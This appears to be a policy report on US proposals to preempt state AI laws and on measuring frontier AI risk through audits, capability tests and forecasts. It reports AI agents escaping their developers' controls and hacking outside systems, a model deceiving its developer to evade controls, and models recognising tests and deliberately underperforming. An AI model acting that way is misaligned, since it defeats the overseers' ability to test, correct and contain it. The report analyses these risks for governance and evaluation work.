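The first proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the Republicans' main budget bill of 2025, offered safety groups nothing in return. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

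The sponsors chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But a Senate rule limits such bills to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. This backfired, Axios (2025) reported. Opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money, not just of the $500 million meant for AI. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, according to CFO Dive.

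On June 29, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent. The ban would last five years, and states could keep laws protecting children online and people's names, images and voices, but they would have to prove that these laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any law that requires changes to a product burdens it somewhat, so companies could have challenged many of the laws the exception was meant to protect. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the text "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" in the committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

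Blackburn backed out a day later. In a statement to Axios (2025), she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. The White House offered to meet part of that condition the following year.

She and Cantwell then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1. Republican opposition to the idea was weaker than that margin suggests. If every Democrat voted for the amendment, it needed only four Republicans, and Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) counted at least four opponents of the moratorium the night before. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was sure to fail.

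Judging by history, the offer was likely to fail. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually override state laws without a federal replacement. Deals become likely when companies fear the growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule, as appliance makers did in 1986. In July 2025 neither California nor New York had a frontier AI law in force, so developers did not yet have many state rules to avoid.

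### The executive order of December 2025

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to reach 60 votes outside a budget bill. In late 2025, Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. LawAI correctly expected the attempt to fail.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025. The order created the Justice Department task force that later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Trump also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He asked his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress that would override many state laws but leave those on child safety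 alone.

The executive order was more a threat than an offer. It made state regulation riskier, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and suing over each law takes time. New York finalized its frontier AI law in March 2026, and Illinois went further by adopting audit requirements. Companies still needed an act of Congress for reliable preemption.

### The White House offer of June 2026

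In June 2026 the White House was working with Blackburn on a trade close to the terms she had set. According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, the administration would support three measures in exchange for preempting some state AI laws:

- the Kids Online Safety Act;
- the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and likeness;
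- age verification requirements.

The deal faced several obstacles. Children's online safety groups were uncomfortable with giving up state laws. White House officials disagreed about how much to preempt. The House version of the Kids Online Safety Act also lacked a duty of care covering harm from features such as endless scrolling, which Blackburn considered essential.

Meanwhile, the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, were trying to add other protections to the defence bill, including a measure against sexual deepfakes. If they succeeded, child-safety groups would get part of what they wanted without accepting any preemption.

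Cruz was reportedly considering a committee session on AI bills for July 29. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he doubted whether Blackburn's package could pass, although later reports said he would support it. He still needed the administration's approval, and nobody had officially scheduled a vote.

This trade would not have addressed catastrophic risk. Depending on how broadly Congress wrote the preemption, groups worried about catastrophe could have lost the California and New York laws in exchange for protections for children and artists that other groups wanted.

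### The Great American AI Act

The first serious offer to safety groups came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed private verifiers every six months. The verifiers would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it obeyed the law.

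In some ways the draft was stronger than the state laws it would have replaced. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so a company would probably have had to report a stolen model before anyone was hurt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have received $100 million a year and become a regulator. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which California covers. Bullock also noticed that the draft left unclear what would happen if a verifier found a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could have fined a company for refusing to hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice.

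The preemption clause caused more opposition. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and the draft exempted state laws on how companies use and sell AI. Bullock doubted that courts would read the clause so narrowly, because they might judge a law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in practice regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law does not let states do.

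For example, a state might forbid companies from offering chatbots that have sexual conversations with children. If a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court could block the law on the grounds that it regulates development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material.

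Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Days before the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, started running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

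### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded by making the preemption much narrower. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports about catastrophic risk from frontier models. States could generally still regulate how people use AI. The bill came close to the one-to-one preemption Bullock had asked for.

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how the bill divides developers into three groups:

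| Developer | Annual or recent revenue | Development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus a safety framework and an outside check that the company follows it |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The above, plus a licensed verifier who judges every six months whether the safeguards are adequate |

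California's law lets a developer write a weak framework and comply by following it. The FRONTIER Act would close that gap for the largest companies by having someone other than the developer judge the framework. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

King supports the bill but found two gaps. A company would have more than the basic duties only if it exceeded both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that had spent $12 billion on development but earned nothing would be exempt from the rest. The government could also raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

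Many critics of the June draft preferred the new bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considered it "meaningfully better" than the draft. An AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as a reason to act.

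Expert support did not lead to a floor vote. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks

By September, Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a Senate bill that sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Leading AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. The talks became more urgent after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

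Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described three main parts of the proposal on September 11:

- Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

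Negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care can adapt as models change, because what counts as reasonable changes too. But a company may learn what the duty requires only after a dispute, and the government may have to rely on evidence the company chose.

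Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that she raised her concerns on the social network X just as the bill was gaining support. Klobuchar also wanted government experts to help test models. Cantwell later set out her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

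The negotiators may also have been concerned with different dangers. Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Most of the incidents that had alarmed Congress over the summer involved AI agents ignoring instructions and breaking into outside systems, which a bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would not have covered.

Disagreements with Anthropic also held up a bill that the three senators had been close to proposing, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, an undated summary of reporting by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, which are court orders that could stop a release. That objection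 is hard to reconcile with Amodei's demand in June that the government be able to block unsafe models.

On September 16, twenty organisations sent the Senate a letter with their minimum terms. They included groups focused on catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and others with wider interests, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories asked for:

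- binding safety standards set by the government and not by companies;
- mandatory audits by independent bodies;
- a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The third demand conflicted with the Senate proposal. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which advocates a halt to frontier development, signed as an individual. His signature suggests that some people who think audits are far from enough will still support a law that requires them.

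Bernie Sanders was preparing a separate bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders for a vote on a rival bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

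Congress also had little time, with the House planning to meet for only one week before the November 3 elections and the Senate for three. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), so Republicans could not be sure he would sign whatever they negotiated.

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). His committee could not take up the bill until after the election, in the final weeks of the outgoing Congress. On December 4, the newsletter Transformer listed three serious frontier bills, none of which was a Cruz–Klobuchar bill.

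### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which showed the public what the company might accept.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills required outside evaluators and overrode state laws on frontier AI. But under Anthropic's bill, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock expected the bill to create the same pressure towards lenient audits that he had predicted under Illinois's law.

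Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge to block a dangerous model. The judge would have given no special weight to the department's expertise or the evaluators' findings, and would have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the company, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not ask the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thought blocking one could become harder than under existing law.

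There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. In June, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model using powers that Congress designed for other purposes, and a hearing would protect a company from a politically motivated order. But a dangerous model could do damage before a court case ends. The FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary act first in an emergency, which suits a fast-moving danger better but gives more power to an official who might abuse it.

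The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim thought its rules on company security were good, and it also addressed models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. Still, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

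### Amodei's November plan

Amodei next proposed a much stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier labs and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause, although Anthropic had delayed training its own next model.

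Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. But a waiting period would slow the leading developer at least as much as the companies behind it, because the leader would have the strongest model to use for research. The criticism applies better to rules with high fixed costs, which startups fear.

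### The three bills of December 2026

Within days of Amodei's proposal, Congress had two new texts stricter than the July FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without preempting stronger state laws.

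The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally and before they are released. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would let the agency stop fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others.

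Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not put his name on the new version.

The table compares the main texts. A dash means that published summaries describe no liability rule or penalty.

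| Text | Preemption | Evaluation | Power to block a model | Liability and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Most state AI laws, for five years | None | None | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Licensed verifiers, every six months | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
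| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules on frontier audits, disclosure and incident reports | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | – |
| Senate proposal, September 2026 | State laws on certain catastrophic risks | In dispute | Government, with a challenge in court | Duty of care |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | State frontier laws and state orders to suspend a model | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, if Commerce proves its case | – |
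| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Liability for models' unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Independent verifiers | Release requires approval | – |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Independent verifiers | Government | – |

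The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. It has one Republican supporter, while the other two have none.

### Why the offers changed

Incidents were probably the most important reason. In 2025, opponents of regulation could say the danger was speculative. By September 2026, AI agents had escaped their developers' controls and hacked outside systems, and members of both parties were calling for more oversight. LaCasse (2026) links that autumn's policy proposals to fears that developers were losing control of their models. Each incident made stricter state laws more likely, so safety groups had less reason to give up state powers for little in return.

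The elections then gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Republicans and companies that want preemption have more reason to settle before then, but Democrats have a reason to wait, because those who disliked the September terms could expect to write the next bill.

The executive branch has also made congressional inaction less attractive to developers. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A company that expected no federal rules if Congress did nothing now faces officials whose demands can change from month to month. A statute might be stricter, but it would be more predictable.

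AI companies and their investors have funded opposing sides of the debate. Leading the Future, which ran the ads against Alex Bores in New York, started in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. A legislator who backs strict rules can therefore expect attack ads but also help in answering them. One who accepts preemption may also face ads, as Trahan did. She narrowed her preemption clause after ARI's campaign and later dropped it for stronger state laws, though she also had the letter from state legislators and months of incidents to consider. Transformer expects AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed that in the midterms.

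These changes may have made safety groups, rather than industry, the side that refuses a deal. The hypothetical package of preemption and audits described earlier is worth 5 points to industry and 2 to safety groups. Suppose industry now has a 10% chance of getting preemption without giving anything in return, which is worth 8 points to industry and −4 to safety groups. Suppose there is also a 60% chance of audits without preemption, which is worth −3 points to industry and 6 to safety groups. Without a deal, industry can then expect 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point and safety groups 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 points, so industry should want the package but safety groups should turn it down.

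Narrower preemption could regain the safety groups' support. If it halves both industry's gain and the safety groups' loss, the package gives industry 4 − 3 = 1 point and safety groups 6 − 2 = 4, so both do better than without a deal. Safety groups may also be too optimistic about the 60%, because Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

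### The case for accepting preemption

Supporters of a trade argue that states cannot regulate AI safety well. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more money, technical expertise and legal authority than any state, and that only it can realistically handle national security. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents.

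King adds that several states could impose duplicate or contradictory duties on the same model. So far, the duties on frontier models have mostly been duplicates, since California and New York copied much of each other's text. But as states add audits and perhaps release rules, a company could face conflicting requirements for a model it offers nationwide.

Preemption also makes some Republicans willing to vote for safety rules. Obernolte had long wanted it, and he accepted audits and emergency powers to get a narrow version. He is not a sponsor of the revised bill, which leaves stronger state laws in place. If a strict bill without preemption cannot pass, safety groups that hold out for one would be giving up an actual audit law for a bill that never becomes law. Waiting until 2029 for a friendlier president would be risky if the most dangerous models arrive sooner.

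### The case against

Almost all US frontier AI law has come from the state powers that safety groups would give up. Bullock himself stresses that state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. The June draft would have stopped states from passing new laws on model development from 2027 through 2029. Three years is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and in that period models will be more capable and voters may want rules that were politically impossible in 2026.

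Federal rules also depend on officials who want to enforce them. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the Commerce Department never licensed competent verifiers, states would lose their powers and get ineffective audits in return. The appliance programme had this problem in the 1990s, when Congress stopped the Energy Department from issuing standards but left most of the limits on states in place.

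Congress could reduce the risk by letting state laws stand until the federal audits begin, and by restoring state powers if the audits stop. It could also limit preemption to duties that federal law replaces. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued in June that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July FRONTIER Act came closer to this than the June draft. But a federal standard that matches state law in 2026 could be weaker than what states would have adopted by 2028.

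Safety groups' strongest reason to refuse the trade may be that they no longer need to offer preemption to get a serious federal bill introduced. To pass one, they still need to offer preemption or something else Republicans value, unless they can find 60 senators and a president willing to sign without it. Industry's best remaining offer is probably support for narrow preemption with real federal enforcement, but it will be worth less to safety groups if more states pass audit laws while Congress waits.

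## Can both sides accept a measure of risk?

Most of the 2026 proposals in Congress would have someone evaluate frontier models or the companies that build them. Safety groups and companies would both like to know how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that probability, so evaluators have to measure something else. The most promising substitute is testing what a model can do. These tests can show both sides that a danger has become realistic, but not how much a law has reduced it.

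### What evaluators can measure

| Measure | Where it comes from | How someone could game it | Who distrusts it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer's records | Train more efficiently, or teach a small model to imitate a large one | Industry, because it ignores how people use a model; safety groups, because it misses dangerous small models |
| Process | Published safety frameworks and audits | Promise little and keep the promise | Safety groups, because a company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model |
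| Capabilities | Tests by the developer or outsiders | The developer tests half-heartedly, or the model underperforms | Safety groups, because a low score can be false comfort; industry, because tests without safeguards can exaggerate the danger |
| Incidents | Reports from developers, employees and outsiders | Don't look for incidents, or define them narrowly | Safety groups, because companies can miss or hide them; industry, because careful monitoring makes a company look worse |
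| Probability of harm | Forecasts by experts | Choose experts who already agree with you | Sceptics, because the forecasts rest heavily on theory; companies, because they can't tell what would satisfy a forecaster |

Computing power is easy to check, but cheaper models catch up to more expensive ones. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a simulated cyberattack in which GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as Anthropic's older Opus 4.5. A test run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. If later developers also need less computation for training, a computing threshold that once covered every dangerous model will start to miss some.

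Process is easier to audit, but companies control much of what the auditor sees. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposed federal law, a developer would write its own framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests giving a regulator the unredacted version in confidence. That would expose missing information, but the regulator would still need a way to judge whether the precautions were adequate. The European code's drafters tried to develop numerical indicators for this purpose but gave up.

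### Why years without a disaster prove little

The simplest test of safety would be to count catastrophes per model-year, meaning one model in use for one year. If the chance that a model causes a catastrophe is p in each model-year, and model-years are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in n model-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is about 3, so after n model-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate per model-year is about 3/n.

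Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 model-years. If companies have 20 frontier models in use at a time, that would take about 150 years.

Even this estimate is optimistic. Developers train their models in similar ways, so one flaw could affect many of them, and 20 similar models provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. Companies also replace their models quickly, so the safety record of a 2026 model is weak evidence about a much more capable successor. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would not be especially reassuring either, because with 20 models in use it would mean about a 2% chance of catastrophe every year.

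Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. But people first have to agree on what counts as an incident. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident still wasn't settled. Counts are also hard to compare, because a developer that reports 40 incidents a year may have more dangerous models than one that reports four, or may monitor them better. And nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, so a fall in incidents can't be converted into a fall in catastrophic risk.

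### The UK's simulated company networks

Capability tests can take place before any harm occurs. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks, gives a model some initial access and tells it to take over the rest.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

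The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

| Model | Network | Successful attempts |
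|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, that GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the fastest run cost only about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

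A dozen runs can establish a high success rate fairly well. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Ten attempts give a less precise estimate when a model's success rate is in the middle of the scale. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could be luck, although the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not.

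The choice of test also affects how sudden the progress looks. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successor always did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found a more gradual improvement between the same two models on tests that include attacks on real software and hardware. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the hardest group. Regulators who relied on Zero Energy alone would have had no warning from GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A set of tests that range in difficulty gives them more time to prepare.

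Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI cites results suggesting that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length would more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A test named in a statute would soon be useless, so someone needs the power to replace it.

### From hacking ability to harm

The results show that these models can break into a fairly secure network without human help, but not how often anyone will use them to do so. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In its work on the earlier networks, AISI also noted that a model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts.

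To estimate harm from a test result, an analyst has to add assumptions. Suppose she thinks that in a given year there is a 10% chance that a dangerous group gets past the safeguards, a 20% chance that the group then defeats its target's defences, and a 5% chance that this leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe that year. A colleague who accepts the same test result but puts the three chances at 50%, 50% and 20% gets 5%, which is 50 times higher.

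Company frameworks avoid this calculation by setting thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI considered its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI assigned the rating at launch, so reaching the threshold did not by itself prevent a release. Safeguards are supposed to prevent misuse of the released model. AISI's test shows what they have to prevent, but a separate test is needed to measure how long a skilled attacker would take to get around them.

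Safeguards at one company may also give only temporary protection. The Decoder reported that downloadable models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer restrict who uses it. But AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether downloadable models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

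Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to test for, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A deal that covered only what evaluators can already measure would leave out both dangers, which are among those that worry safety groups most.

### Models that recognise a test

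Unlike a refrigerator in a laboratory, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, for example because a company network looks artificial or a request seems designed to tempt it. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately fail. This possibility is part of the reason MIRI distrusts testing.

The problem makes low scores less reliable than high ones. A model can't take over a network without the necessary skill, so success on Zero Energy is convincing evidence of that skill. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluators may not have drawn it out or the model may have held back. A developer that wants a low score also has little reason to investigate why the model failed.

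Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret. If evaluators give a model 3,000 chances to deceive its operators and it never does, the 3/n rule implies that its rate of deception should be below 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of the situations as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 were informative, and the upper bound rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the evaluators have learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Evaluators usually don't know how many of the tests the model recognised.

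Companies can object that such tests may also overstate risk, because a model that suspects a scenario is fictional might play along and misbehave in a way it would not with real people. More realistic tests would help with both problems, as would monitoring models in ordinary use. But monitoring finds problems only after release and requires access to what customers are doing.

### Sceptics and worried experts look for evidence they would both accept

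People who disagree about AI risk could agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records of prediction. The worried group were experts, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

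For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and joined video calls in which each had to summarise an opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

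The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their forecasts credited the public and political response to AI in those months. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might narrow the gap by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For some of these events, the table shows each group's median forecasts of the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did.

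| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Forecast if it happens, worried group | Forecast if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
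| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

The first event was the best shared indicator. It would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, and if it did not happen, the worried group would become somewhat less worried. But the researchers expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The escapes by AI agents in 2026 resemble part of this event, but it would count only if evaluators found all three abilities in models operating outside the laboratory.

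Mandatory testing would not have changed the forecast of the median member of each group, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to measure a law's success by how much it reassures people. This doesn't prove that testing is useless, because participants spent at most ten minutes on the question and may have reasoned that a government would require testing only if AI had become more dangerous.

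The forecasts also depended on how the researchers asked. In a quick forecast, the worried group's median rose to 37% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly incidents. On a similar question that participants considered for longer, it fell to 17%. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't establish what the public or AI companies would accept as evidence.

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of deaths on that scale by 2100 was 1%.

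A second group of opponents found more to agree on by discussing policy. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world very quickly once it can automate AI research, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that it will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, several authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then helped them write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

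Both camps want governments to require developers to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent audits of models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and detailed reports from developers on why they consider their systems safe. They agree that evaluations often miss cases in which a model's goals differ from those its developers intended, and that people should therefore treat every AI system as potentially untrustworthy.

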